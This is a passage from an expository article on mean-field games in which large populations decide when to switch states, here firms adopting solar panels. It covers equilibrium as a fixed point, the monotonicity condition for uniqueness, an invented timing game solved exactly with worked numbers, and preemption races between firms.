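# Mean-field games with congestion costs: how large populations choose when to switch

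## What a mean-field game is

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of how a very large population of decision-makers behaves when each one's best choice depends on what the rest do. Examples include commuters choosing when to leave home and companies choosing when to adopt a new technology. Because each individual has a negligible effect on the total, theorists replace the individual opponents with one statistical summary of their choices, such as the fraction who have already adopted, and work out how a typical member of the population would respond to it. Lasry and Lions (2007) chose the name in *Mean field games* by analogy with physics, where a "mean field" is the average influence of many particles on any one of them.

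In some mean-field games, each agent starts in one state and decides when to switch to another. Its costs depend on how many others have already switched.

### One firm's problem

*Structural properties in the diffusion of the solar photovoltaic in Italy* (Flandoli, Leocata and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of firms deciding when to install solar panels. Italy subsidised the panels from a limited budget. A firm that waited while others signed up would find the subsidy harder to get, so each firm had a reason to care about when the others signed up.

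In game theory each firm is a player, and its strategy is a plan for every moment and every situation it might meet. "Install in March" is a strategy, and so is "install once twenty rivals have". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a set "self-countering" because each strategy is a best reply to the others. Nash proved that a game has at least one equilibrium whenever finitely many players each have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group.

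A firm is in state D, which Flandoli and colleagues call "Deliberating", until it installs, and then it moves to state G, for "Green". G is absorbing, meaning that a firm never leaves it.

A firm in D controls its switching rate, λ. Over a short interval of length h, it moves to G with probability of about λ times h. At a rate of 0.5 per year, a firm has roughly a 1% chance of switching in the next week and a 39% chance within the year, and its average wait is two years. The randomness can represent ordinary delays in getting permits, finance and builders. Raising the rate takes money or effort, so a firm has to decide how high to set it. In other models, the agent chooses the moment of switching directly.

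How hard the firm should try to switch depends on how much it would lose by staying in its current state. The value function measures this loss. For each state and time, it gives the lowest expected cost the firm can achieve from then on, given how the other players behave. If a firm in G has no further costs, its value there is zero, and its value in D equals the cost it would avoid by switching.

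### Why N players are too many

With two firms there are four joint states: neither has installed, only firm A has, only firm B has, or both have. Each extra firm doubles the number of joint states, so N firms have 2 to the power N. Thirty firms have more than a billion, and for 300 firms the number has 91 digits. To respond to the exact joint state, a firm needs a switching rate and a value for every joint state at every moment. The firms' problems also have to be solved together, because each firm's best rates depend on the other firms' rates.

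Economists call this growth the curse of dimensionality. It takes a second form when time moves in discrete steps, because a player must average over everything that all the others might do before the next step. Doraszelski and Judd (2012), in *Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games*, consider 14 firms with three possible moves each, which gives 3^14, or nearly 4.8 million, combinations to sum over. In continuous time, if firms move independently, two of them almost never move at the same instant, so the sum has only 28 terms. Doraszelski and Judd estimate that finding an equilibrium takes about 20 minutes in continuous time and more than a year in discrete time. However, continuous time does not reduce the number of joint states.

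The usual remedy there is to treat the firms as interchangeable. If all firms are alike, and each cares only about how many others have installed, not which ones, then the joint state is a count from 0 to N. It has N+1 possible values, or 301 for 300 firms. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2018), in *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game*, set up a two-state switching game in this way. Each player knows only its own state and the number of others in each state. The equilibrium comes from a system of differential equations, one for each combination of own state and count.

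A computer can handle that system when there are two states, so the benefit of going further is partly clarity. The equations still depend on one another, because each switch by a rival moves a firm to the next count, which ties the value at each count to the values at neighbouring counts. Adding states also makes the number of possible head-counts large. If 100 identical firms could each be at any of ten stages of installation, there would be more than four trillion.

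Apart from the arithmetic, it becomes hard to believe that each player tracks all the others as the number of players grows (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011, *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*). A factory owner, for example, does not revise a solar plan every time another factory in Italy signs a contract.

### Replacing the rivals with a curve

In a large population the owner doesn't need to. Suppose each firm independently has a 50% chance of having installed by a certain date. Among 10 firms, the actual share will typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points. Among 100 firms the typical difference is 5 points, and among 10,000 it is half a point. As N grows, the adopter share p(t), the fraction of firms in state G at time t, loses its randomness and becomes a smooth curve that a firm can treat much like a timetable.

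This is the central simplification. The firm's problem now involves only its own state and the clock, because the clock determines p(t). To find the value in D, written v_D(t), look a short time h ahead. During that time the firm pays a running cost c, which depends on its chosen rate λ and on the adopter share. With probability λh it reaches G and its costs end. Otherwise it is still in D and faces v_D(t+h). The best it can do is therefore

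v_D(t) = min over λ of [ c(λ, p(t))·h + (1 − λh)·v_D(t+h) ].

Letting h shrink to zero gives a differential equation:

−dv_D/dt = min over λ of [ c(λ, p(t)) − λ·v_D(t) ].

The bracket expresses a trade-off: a higher rate λ costs more now but gives the firm a better chance of avoiding the remaining cost v_D. The firm raises λ until a small further increase would cost as much as it saves, so it chooses a higher rate when v_D is larger. The equation is called a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. One solves it backward from the closing date T, when nothing is left to pay and v_D(T) = 0.

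The share itself obeys an equation that runs forward from its starting value. If every firm still in D uses the rate λ(t), then

dp/dt = (1 − p(t))·λ(t),

since only the fraction 1 − p is left to switch. That makes two equations where the game with counts needed hundreds, although swapping a finite population for a smooth curve is an approximation and needs a proof of its own.

### Equilibrium as a loop

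The two equations feed each other. Firms choose their rates in view of the curve p(t), and their rates produce the curve. A mean-field equilibrium is a curve that survives the round trip:

1. Guess a path p(t) for the adopter share, from the start to time T.
2. Solve one firm's problem against that path, working backward, to find its best switching rate at each moment.
3. Let every firm use that rate, and compute the path of the share that results, working forward.
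4. Compare the two paths. If they match, the guess is an equilibrium. If not, try another.

A one-year example with made-up numbers illustrates the loop. No firm has panels yet, and each picks its probability λ of installing them this year. Effort costs λ²/2. A firm without panels at the end of the year loses 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the share that installed, because the subsidy gets scarcer as more firms claim it. Minimising the expected total, λ²/2 + (1 − λ)(0.3 + 0.4p), gives λ = 0.3 + 0.4p. If firms expect 20% to install, each chooses λ = 0.38, so 38% install. If they expect 80%, 62% install. The expectation is correct only at 50%. In this example, repeatedly using each answer as the next guess leads to 50% (0.2, 0.38, 0.452, 0.481 and so on), but in general that procedure can fail to converge.

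In the full game, the guess is a whole curve instead of one number. An input that comes back unchanged is called a fixed point, and Gomes and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that their two-state game always has such a curve. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one. If firms responded weakly to low adoption and strongly to high adoption, a small expected share and a large one could both be self-confirming. They needed an extra condition on the costs to rule this out.

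The loop also distinguishes a game from plain imitation. In Flandoli and colleagues' model, Italian households become more likely to install as the current share of adopters rises. The firms instead plan at the outset using a forecast of the future share, and may move early because they expect others to. In equilibrium that forecast is correct, which is a demanding assumption about the firms.

### The three assumptions

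The first assumption is that agents are identical, with the same costs, options and information. Real firms differ; a warehouse with a large flat roof, for example, has more reason to install solar panels than an office on the third floor. Theorists can relax the assumption by sorting agents into classes and following each class separately, which requires more equations.

Each agent must also have negligible influence. One firm's switch changes the share by 1/N, and the firm ignores that change when it plans. The assumption fails if a single company can use up a third of the subsidy fund, because its rivals would then have reason to track that company individually. Adlakha and colleagues make the absence of such dominant players a central condition for the approximation to work. The averaging also requires random shocks to be independent across firms. A late delivery at one firm barely affects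 the share in a large population, but a surprise cut in the subsidy hits all firms at once and makes the share unpredictable.

Finally, agents interact only through an aggregate, here the adopter share. This fits well when factories compete for one national fund, but not when they copy their neighbours. Copying depends on which factories have installed and where they are, and the adopter share doesn't include that information.

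### Where the idea came from

Game theorists had studied crowds long before 2006. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's theorem to a continuum of players. One can picture the players as points on a line of length one, where a group's weight is the length it covers. The game is "nonatomic" because a single player has no weight. Schmeidler also proved that, under a restriction on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which nobody has to randomise. Intuitively, 40% of a crowd choosing an action can have the same effect on payoffs as every player choosing it with probability 40%.

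Schmeidler's players choose once, but a solar firm can wait and choose again tomorrow. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal brought time into games with a continuum of players in 1988. Two groups then independently developed the theory in its present form. Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, began with Nash equilibria among N players and derived the mean-field equations by letting N go to infinity. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, approached the subject as control engineers interested in problems such as power control in wireless networks. They objected that ordinary Nash strategies require every agent to know every other agent's state. They instead looked for a "mutually consistent pair", meaning a mass effect and individual strategies that are optimal against it and together produce it. This is the loop described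 above.

Economists who study industries were working on a similar idea. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics With Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) introduces "oblivious equilibrium", in which each firm decides based on its own state and the long-run average state of its industry, without tracking its competitors' current positions. A constant average suits an industry that has settled down, but the spread of a new technology is a transition, so a switching game needs the whole path p(t). *Continuous time finite state mean field games* (Gomes, Mohr and Souza, 2012) develops the theory in that form for any finite number of states, with a forward equation for the population and a backward equation for the value.

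## How a crowd can raise the cost of switching

In a switching game, a crowd can slow people down or make them hurry, depending on which cost it raises. Many mean-field papers, including *Mean field games with congestion* (Achdou and Porretta, 2017), use "congestion" for the cost of moving through a dense crowd, as when someone crosses a packed square. A model with only two states has no space to move through. Other people's switching can instead raise the cost of staying in D, of making the switch, or of being in G.

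### Late-arrival cost

A late-arrival cost is a running cost for agents in D that grows with the adopter share. In its simplest form, the cost is p(t) per unit of time in D and zero in G. Flandoli and colleagues use this form for the Italian solar subsidy, and they point out that the same formula could represent a wish to imitate.

In their model, each firm also pays σ²λ² for switching at rate λ, where σ sets how much faster switching costs. The firm's best rate is then v_D(t)/(2σ²). If the share stayed at p for a very long time, the value in D would settle at 2σ√p and the best rate at √p/σ. With σ = 1, a firm would switch at a rate of 0.2 if 4% of firms had adopted and 0.8 if 64% had. In the actual game the share changes, so the rate depends on both current and expected future shares.

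Economists call actions strategic complements when others' switching makes an agent more willing to switch, and strategic substitutes when it makes the agent less willing. Late-arrival costs produce complements, as do bank runs. *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (Nutz, San Martin and Tan, 2019) studies a game based on a bank run, in which each client earns interest at rate r but loses everything if the bank fails before the client withdraws. The client estimates the failure rate as Y + cρ, where Y is a private signal that can only rise, ρ is the fraction of clients who have already left and c measures how strongly their leaving affects the estimate. The client withdraws once the estimated rate reaches r. If the interest rate is 5%, the private signal 3% and c 4%, the client leaves when half the others have left. Each departure brings the remaining clients closer to leaving, so whole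 groups can leave together, and the game can have several equilibria.

### Crowd-dependent switching price

Here the agent pays once, at the moment it switches, and the price depends on how many have switched before it:

k(p) = k₀ + k₁p, with k₁ > 0.

Scarce installers are a common example. When a town has a few qualified roofers and their order books fill up, they quote the next customer a higher price than the last.

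Whether this speeds up a firm or slows it down depends on when the other firms switch. Let c be what the firm loses per year by not having panels, and r the interest rate. If it waits a little longer, it loses c per year and pays whatever the price has risen by, but it keeps its money and earns interest on it. Installing now is better than waiting briefly if

c + (yearly rise in the price) > r × (current price).

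Suppose panels cost €10,000, a firm loses €400 a year without them, and the interest rate is 5%. If the price is steady, waiting a year costs the firm €400 and earns it €500 in interest, so it waits. If the firm expects the price to rise by €300 over the year, waiting costs €700, so it installs now. If a rush to install has already pushed the price to €16,000 and the firm expects it to stay there, waiting costs €400 and earns €800, so the firm waits.

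Past installations have raised the price, which discourages a firm from switching now. But if the firm expects others to install soon and raise the price further, it has a reason to switch before they do. Switching is therefore a substitute for past adoption and a complement to future adoption.

Both effects also appear when the firm controls a rate instead of a date. With an effort cost of λ²/2 and no further costs in G, its best rate is v_D(t) − k(p(t)), or zero if that is negative, where v_D is the expected cost of still being in D. A higher price today lowers the rate directly, while higher prices later raise v_D and so raise the rate today. If the price goes up by €1 at every date, v_D rises by less than €1, because the firm might never switch, so the net effect is to slow the firm down.

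### Destination crowding

With destination crowding, the benefit of being in G falls as others arrive. This benefit can be written as b₀ − b₁p per unit of time, or equivalently as a running cost in G that grows with p. For example, solar owners who sell their surplus at midday all sell during the same hours, so the midday price drops as more of them enter.

In this case, agents become slower to switch as others switch. Suppose that solar panels bring in €1,000 − €800p a year, where p is the share of firms that have installed them, and that installation costs a fixed €10,000, on which the yearly interest is €500. Firms enter until p reaches 62.5%, when entry stops being profitable. A firm that expects many others to enter has no extra reason to hurry, because later entrants will push the price down whether it entered early or late. Their arrival only makes entering less valuable. A very large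 firm might enter early to deter rivals, but no firm in a mean-field game is big enough to do that.

*Socio-economic applications of finite state mean field games* (Gomes, Velho and Wolfram, 2014) gives one example in which a crowd deters people and one in which it attracts them. In the first, consumers choose between two goods, and the price of a good rises with the share of people buying it. In the second, scientists choose between two research paradigms and are more productive in the one with more people, which offers more conferences and collaborators.

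Whether others' switching hurts an agent is a separate question from whether it makes the agent more eager to switch. A late-arrival cost and destination crowding both hurt someone, but they have opposite effects on behaviour. Others' actions can also help an agent while giving it less reason to act. In *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games*, Huang and Ma (2019) study a game, which they link to vaccination and network security, where each player has a risk level x that drifts upward until the player makes a costly effort that resets it to zero. Others' efforts benefit everyone because a player's cost rises with the population's average risk z. In one of their examples the cost is x(c + z), where c is a constant, and the highest effort cost at which a player ever acts is proportional to c + z. As the others become safer, z falls and the player has less reason to act, so their effort substitutes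 for the player's own. Huang and Ma prove that the game's stationary equilibrium, in which the average risk stays constant, is unique.

### The monotonicity condition

Lasry and Lions gave a test that separates these cases, and it is the standard route to showing that a game has only one equilibrium. For two states, write f(D, p) and f(G, p) for the running cost in each state when the adopter share is p. The monotonicity condition requires that, for any two shares p and p′,

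[f(G, p) − f(G, p′)]·(p − p′) + [f(D, p) − f(D, p′)]·[(1 − p) − (1 − p′)] ≥ 0.

Each product multiplies the change in a state's cost by the change in the share of agents there. Since D loses exactly the agents that G gains, the condition simplifies to requiring that the cost of being in G minus the cost of being in D not fall as the adopter share rises. Gomes and colleagues interpret this condition in their two-state game as a penalty on crowded states. With more than two states, the condition adds up the same products over all of them.

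A late-arrival cost has f(D, p) = p and f(G, p) = 0. The product for G is zero and the product for D is (p − p′)·(p′ − p), so the total is −(p − p′)². This is negative whenever the two shares differ, so the condition fails. For shares of 60% and 20%, the total is −0.16.

With destination crowding, f(G, p) = p and f(D, p) = 0. The total is (p − p′)², which is +0.16 for the same pair, so the condition holds.

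Many real cases mix the two. If the subsidy fund runs low while midday electricity gets cheaper, the costs might be ap in D and bp in G. The total is then (b − a)(p − p′)², and the condition holds if crowding in G is at least as strong as the late-arrival cost.

### Why the sign matters for uniqueness

Under the monotonicity condition, a game cannot have two equilibria that start from the same share. Suppose it did, and one led to more adopters. Firms on that path must have chosen higher switching rates at some point, which they would do only if they had more to gain from switching. But under the condition, more adopters make G less attractive compared with D, so those firms would have less to gain. With a late-arrival cost, more adopters increase the gain from switching, so this argument no longer rules out a second equilibrium.

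The formal proof follows the product

Φ(t) = (p − p̃)·[(v_G − v_D) − (ṽ_G − ṽ_D)],

where the tilde marks the second equilibrium. Φ is zero at the start, because the shares are equal. After that it cannot rise. Its rate of change is minus the monotonicity expression, minus another non-negative amount that arises because the firms on each path respond optimally to that path. At the closing date Φ equals the monotonicity expression for the closing costs, so it cannot be negative if those costs pass the test too. The only possibility left is that Φ is zero throughout. If the inequality is strict whenever the shares differ, the two paths must be the same.

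The monotonicity condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Bayraktar and Zhang (2019), in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*, study a follow-the-crowd game in which a player's running cost is the share of players in the other state. The monotonicity expression is −2(p − p′)², which is negative whenever p and p′ differ, so the condition fails. Each player chooses a rate of switching between the two states, and everyone also switches involuntarily at a background rate. Bayraktar and Zhang prove that the equilibrium is still unique if the background rate is at least ½, because enough involuntary movement keeps the population from locking into one state. Below ½ there may be several equilibria, and their number grows with the length of the game.

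*On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) warns that, in some other mean-field games, a strong version of the condition can determine the agents' value function without determining the population's path. This can happen when agents have several equally good ways to behave. The problem does not arise in the two-state game with a quadratic effort cost, because each value function gives exactly one best switching rate.

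### Why the test leaves out the switching price

The condition compares the costs of being in a state, but an agent incurs the switching cost k(p) only when it leaves one. So k(p) is not part of f(D, p) or f(G, p).

The proof above assumes that an agent's cost splits into an effort part that does not depend on the crowd and a state part that does not depend on the effort. *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games* (2018) lists this split among the assumptions of its uniqueness theorem, together with switching rates that do not depend on the population. A switching price breaks the split because the expected payment per unit of time, λ·k(p), multiplies the agent's chosen switching rate by a price that depends on the crowd. Gomes and colleagues meet the same difficulty in an example where phone companies offer a bonus to customers who change provider, which is a negative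 switching price. Their example fits the separable form of the condition only when the bonus is constant.

More general theorems require further conditions. Guéant (2011), in *Existence and uniqueness result for mean field games with congestion effect*, allows the cost of moving to depend on the shares of the population in both the state an agent leaves and the one it enters. An equilibrium exists under broad assumptions. For uniqueness, Guéant also limits how the crowd may affect the Hamiltonian, which is the largest net gain per unit of time that an agent can get by choosing its switching rate. For costs of moving through a dense crowd, Achdou and Porretta use a comparable condition due to Lions. If the cost of moving is quadratic in speed, the equilibrium is unique as long as that cost grows no faster than the square of the density and the cost of being in a place does not fall with density.

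The crowd can also change switching rates directly, rather than through the cost of switching. Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026), in *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian*, add to each agent's chosen rate an uncontrolled part that depends on the population. They prove uniqueness if crowding in the states is strong enough to outweigh this effect. With two states, an involuntary rate of p² out of D and a crowding cost of bp in G, their condition works out to b > 18 + 8g, where g is the largest difference in value between the two states. This requires a lot of crowding, and g may itself grow with b.

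Uniqueness can be checked directly for a linear switching price k₀ + k₁p, with an effort cost of λ²/2 and costs of being in D and G that do not depend on the crowd. The rate of change of Φ then has one extra term, which is minus the product of the difference between the two paths' adoption speeds and the difference between their prices. This term equals the rate of change of −(k₁/2)(p − p̃)². Since the paths start together, it integrates to −(k₁/2) times the squared gap at the closing date, which cannot be positive if k₁ > 0. The equilibrium is therefore unique, even though a rising price does not meet Guéant's condition. If installers got cheaper with practice, k₁ would be negative and this proof would fail because the extra term would have the wrong sign.

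## An exactly solved game in which each adopter raises the price

Few switching games have a solution a reader can check by hand. The example below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

Each firm in a very large population can switch once, at any time t from 0 onwards. Switching at time t brings a benefit of

B(t) = 10 − (t − 5)²,

which rises until t = 5, when the technology has matured, and then falls. The firm also pays a crowd-dependent switching price of 4 times the adopter share p at that moment. Its payoff is therefore 10 − (t − 5)² − 4p. If several firms switch at the same instant, a lottery puts them in order and each pays the price for its place. A firm on its own would wait until t = 5 and earn 10.

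### Solving the game for a very large population

Suppose every firm waits until t = 5. On average, a firm has half the population ahead of it in the lottery, so it pays 2 and earns 8. But a firm that adopts at t = 4.9 pays nothing and gives up only 0.01 in benefit, so it earns 9.99. Every firm waiting until t = 5 is therefore not an equilibrium.

The same happens to any group that plans to switch together. If a fraction m of all firms switches at one instant, the average member pays for everyone who switched earlier plus half of the group, and that half adds 2m to its price. A firm can avoid the extra 2m at almost no cost by switching a moment earlier, so in equilibrium the share of firms that have switched must rise smoothly.

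Every date at which firms switch must also give the same payoff, because otherwise firms would leave the worse dates for the better ones. The last firm's payoff shows what that common payoff is. With the whole population ahead of it, that firm pays 4 whenever it goes, so it goes at t = 5 and earns 6. Everyone else must earn 6 too:

10 − (t − 5)² − 4p(t) = 6, so p(t) = 1 − (5 − t)²/4.

The share of adopters is 0 at t = 3 and 1 at t = 5. A firm that adopts before 3 pays nothing but gets a benefit below 6, and one that adopts after 5 pays 4 for a benefit below 10, so both net less than 6. Adoption cannot pause between 3 and 5, because a firm that adopted just before the pause would do better to wait until it ended and get a higher benefit at the same price. This is therefore the only equilibrium.

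During the rush, the price rises at a rate of 2(5 − t), the same rate as the benefit, so a firm neither gains nor loses by waiting. Half the firms have adopted by t = 3.59. On average, a firm pays a price of 2 and loses another 2 in benefit by adopting early. A planner could avoid the loss of benefit.

A firm in this equilibrium is indifferent between all dates from 3 to 5, so its incentives alone don't explain why the population spreads over those dates in the proportions equilibrium requires. One possible explanation is that each firm draws its date at random, with probability p(t) of having adopted by time t. Anderson, Smith and Park (2017) offer another in *Rushes in Large Timing Games*, which studies a wide class of such games. If the firms' payoffs differ very slightly, each firm has its own best date, and the overall pattern stays close to the original.

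Economists call a contest to act before others preemption. In *Greed, Fear, and Rushes* (Park and Smith, 2009), players commit to a stopping time, and their payoff is a time factor that rises and then falls, multiplied by a reward that depends on their place in the order. As in the game above, gradual preemption has to end exactly at the best date for acting alone, since a last player who stopped earlier would gain by waiting. Park and Smith mention the hiring of American judicial clerks long before they finish law school as an example of acting too early. In their model a mass of players stops at one instant because the best place is somewhere in the middle of the order. In the game above the first place is always the best, so no player wants to act at the same moment as others.

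The exception is a game that opens late. Suppose firms can switch only from t = 3.2 onwards. A firm that switched alone at t = 3.2 would earn 6.76, which is more than 6, and no other firm could switch before it. So 38% of the firms switch immediately, paying 0.76 on average and earning 6. This raises the price to 1.52, which is too high for the current benefit, so nobody else switches until t = 3.43, when the share starts rising again along the old curve. Anderson and colleagues call an opening rush "alarm", and "panic" if it includes the whole population. Their theorems assume slightly different payoffs, but the same reasoning applies. Here panic occurs if the game opens after t = 3.59. If it opens at t = 4, everyone switches at once and earns 7, compared with 6 when it opens at t = 3.2.

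### N firms that commit in advance

Now let there be N firms, with the price again equal to 4 times the share that has already switched. Each firm picks its switching date without seeing what the others do. Game theorists call this an open-loop strategy, one that depends only on time.

In the symmetric equilibrium each firm draws its date from the same distribution. Let F_N(t) be the probability that a given firm has gone by time t. A firm switching at t has N − 1 rivals, of whom it expects (N − 1)F_N(t) to be ahead of it, so its expected price is 4F_N(t)(N − 1)/N. A firm that goes last pays 4(N − 1)/N. As before, the last date must be 5, and everyone earns the same as a firm that goes then, which is 10 − 4(N − 1)/N, or 6 + 4/N. Setting the payoff at time t equal to this gives

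F_N(t) = 1 − (5 − t)²·N / (4(N − 1)).

With finitely many firms, switching starts a little later than in the limit. With four firms, the earliest switching date is 3.27 instead of 3. From then on, the limit curve p(t) lies above the finite one by exactly (1 − p(t))/(N − 1). At t = 4, for example, each of the four firms has switched with probability 0.667, while the limit share is 0.75. The gap is widest at the finite game's earliest switching date, where it equals 1/N.

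The solution is this simple because the price is proportional to the share. The number of firms ahead is random, but only its average affects the expected price. If the price rose at an increasing rate with the share, a firm would also have to allow for the spread around that average.

If all N firms use the limit strategy, a firm that switches at time t expects to pay slightly less than in the limit, because at most N − 1 firms are ahead of it, and it earns 6 + 4p(t)/N. Averaged over its random switching date, this comes to 6 + 2/N. The payoff is highest at t = 5, so a firm that waited until then would earn 6 + 4/N. The best deviation therefore gains 2/N, or c/(2N) if the price is c times the share. With four firms the gain is 0.5, and with 100 it is 0.02. A set of strategies is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing its own strategy,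 so all firms using the limit strategy is such an equilibrium with epsilon equal to 2/N. The general approximation theorem extends this idea to games that nobody can solve exactly.

Other games with commitment behave less smoothly. *Caller Number Five and Related Timing Games* (Park and Smith, 2008) studies games with finitely many players, whose rewards depend on the order in which they stop. When players want to be neither first nor last, slow periods can alternate with sudden rushes.

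### N firms that watch each other

Firms can usually see what their rivals have done. A strategy that reacts to how many others have switched is called a feedback strategy, and we can solve for it by working backwards from the last firm.

With four firms, the price is 0 for the first to switch, 1 for the second, 2 for the third and 3 for the fourth. The last firm has no competitors left, so it waits until t = 5 and earns 7. When two firms remain, the next to switch earns 8 − (5 − t)² and the other will earn 7, so switching next is worse than staying before t = 4 and better after it. If both planned to wait beyond t = 4, each would want to switch slightly before the other, so one of them switches at t = 4. The same reasoning with three firms left requires 9 − (5 − t)² = 7, which gives t ≈ 3.59, and with four it requires 10 − (5 − t)² = 7, which gives t ≈ 3.27.

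The four firms therefore switch at about 3.27, 3.59, 4 and 5, and each earns 7, the same as when they commit in advance. In both cases a firm can earn 7 by switching last, at t = 5, and competition for the earlier places eliminates any higher payoff.

| Time | Limit share | 4 firms, committed (expected share) | 4 firms, reacting | 100 firms, committed (expected share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
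| 3.5 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.432 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| 4.5 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With N reacting firms, the j-th switch happens when (5 − t)² = 4(N − j)/N, which is exactly when the limit curve reaches j/N. The actual share therefore rises in steps of 1/N, meeting the limit curve at every switch and staying below it in between. The dates on which reacting firms switch are certain, although the order in which the firms switch is not. The committed firms' dates are random.

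### Preemption when the technology gets cheaper

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) introduced the idea that rivals race to adopt first until doing so is no better than adopting later. In its model, the cost of adopting a technology falls over time, so a firm would like to wait, but the first adopter earns extra profit until its rival follows.

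Steg (2016) plots the model for two sets of numbers in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*. With time measured in years and the initial cost scaled to €1 million, the cost falls by 8% a year and the interest rate is 2%. In one version, a firm earns €30,000 a year as the only adopter and €12,000 a year once both have adopted, while a firm that has not adopted earns nothing.

A year's delay saves a firm about 10% of the cost, counting interest. The second adopter gives up €12,000 a year by waiting, so it adopts when the cost reaches €120,000, after 26.5 years. A firm sure of going first would give up €30,000 a year by waiting, so it would adopt when the cost reached €300,000, after 15 years. In today's money, the first adopter would then earn about €358,000 and the second about €283,000.

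If the firms commit to dates in advance, as in earlier work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, those two dates are an equilibrium and the first firm earns more. If they can watch each other, the dates are no longer an equilibrium, because the second firm would rather adopt just before year 15 and take the larger payoff. Its rival would then want to go earlier still. The undercutting stops at about year 7.2, when the technology costs €562,000 and going first is worth the same €283,000 as going second. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. The threat of being beaten removes the advantage of going first and brings the first adoption forward by almost eight years.

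Steg's other version changes two numbers. Each firm earns €6,000 a year until someone adopts. After that, a sole adopter earns €22,000 a year and the other firm earns nothing. If the firms race, the first adopts after about 13 years and each earns about €352,000. If both wait and adopt together after 35 years, each earns about €419,000. That is more than the €410,000 a firm could get by adopting alone at the best earlier moment, so waiting is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that late joint adoption can be an equilibrium when there is little to gain from preemption.

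*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) gives a procedure for finding how long firms can delay a race. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, they can delay it until adopting first and adopting second are worth the same, or indefinitely if joint waiting is profitable enough. In the invented game, the firms cannot wait together. Two firms that planned to switch together at t = 5 would earn 9 each, but either could earn almost 10 by switching just before. Joint waiting requires that a firm's adoption hurt those who have not yet adopted, as it does in Steg's second version, but a waiting firm in the invented game has no income to lose.

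Fudenberg and Tirole also found that payoffs are not always equalized in markets with more than two firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, restore equal payoffs for any number of firms by assuming that what a firm earns before investing does not depend on how many others have invested. The invented game meets that assumption, and its four firms do earn equal payoffs. But Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler also find that firms may invest at the same moment even though each investment lowers the others' profits. With three firms, the race between the last two can make the second investment so early that the first investor would be alone only briefly. If that time alone adds little to profits, no firm pays to invest earlier, and the first two invest together. That cannot happen in the invented game, because the first firm keeps its lower price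 however soon the next one follows.

### Two firms at the same instant

The backward calculation ignored that at t = 4 two firms want to adopt but only one should. If both adopt, each pays the price of an average place in the order and regrets it. In discrete time the firms could randomise in each period, but continuous time has no next period to wait for.

With two firms, the first to switch pays nothing and the second pays 2, so the payoff to going first is L(t) = 10 − (5 − t)² and the payoff to going second is F = 8. These payoffs are equal at t = 3.59. If both firms switch at once, the lottery gives each an average payoff of M(t) = L(t) − 1, which is 7 at t = 3.59.

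A firm will switch at 3.59 only if waiting is risky. Waiting a little longer raises L at a rate of 2(5 − t), but the firm loses the difference between L and F if its rival switches first. For the risk to offset the gain, the rival must be switching at a rate of at least 2(5 − t)/(L − F). Because L and F are almost equal just after 3.59, this rate is very high there, at about 1,000 per unit of time when t is 0.001 past 3.59. Its integral over any interval starting at 3.59 is infinite, so the rival must already have switched at 3.59 with certainty. But then both firms switch at 3.59 and each gets 7, when waiting would have given 8. No ordinary probability distribution over dates can therefore support the equilibrium, as Steg (2016) proves for the technology game in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*.

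Fudenberg and Tirole's solution is to give each firm, in addition to a distribution over dates, an intensity α between 0 and 1 for each instant. The firms then act as if they played an endless series of rounds inside that instant, each switching with probability α in every round until at least one has gone. The intensity that leaves a rival indifferent is

α = (L − F)/(L − M).

Suppose that neither firm has adopted by t = 3.8. Then L is 8.56, M is 7.56 and α is 0.56. Each firm goes first alone with probability 0.31, and both go together with probability 0.39. Each firm's expected payoff is exactly 8, the same as going second, because the risk of going together cancels the advantage of going first. As t decreases towards 3.59, α and the probability of going together both fall to zero. At t = 3.59, each firm goes first with probability one half.

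Steg links this artificial-looking construction to games that people could play by restricting adoption in the technology game to a grid of dates. Each grid gives a unique symmetric equilibrium in which firms react optimally at each step. As the grid gets finer, the outcomes converge to Fudenberg and Tirole's, where the first adoption comes when L equals F and each firm is equally likely to make it. In asymmetric equilibria, firms can take turns being the one who adopts, and the limit may then depend on the grid and on whose turn comes first. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) describes the underlying problem as a loss of information, in which many rounds of action and reaction collapse into a single moment when somebody acts with probability one.

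Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler avoid the problem with a rule. If n firms try to invest at the same instant, a lottery lets one through, and the others see this and may reconsider. The four dates of the invented game are an equilibrium under that rule. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, object to such devices because the risk of moving together is a main feature of a race. They instead extend Fudenberg and Tirole's intensities to payoffs that change unpredictably. The choice between the two approaches matters little for two identical firms that start before the race, since the first switch comes at 3.59 either way. But if neither has switched by t = 3.8, the lottery rule would give each an average of 8.28 instead of 8.

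This difficulty shrinks as the population grows. When two of the N firms in the invented game adopt at the same moment, each pays on average 2/N more than if it had adopted just before the other. With 100 firms the extra cost is 0.02, and in the limit a firm can ignore it.

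## Choosing how fast to switch when late arrival costs more

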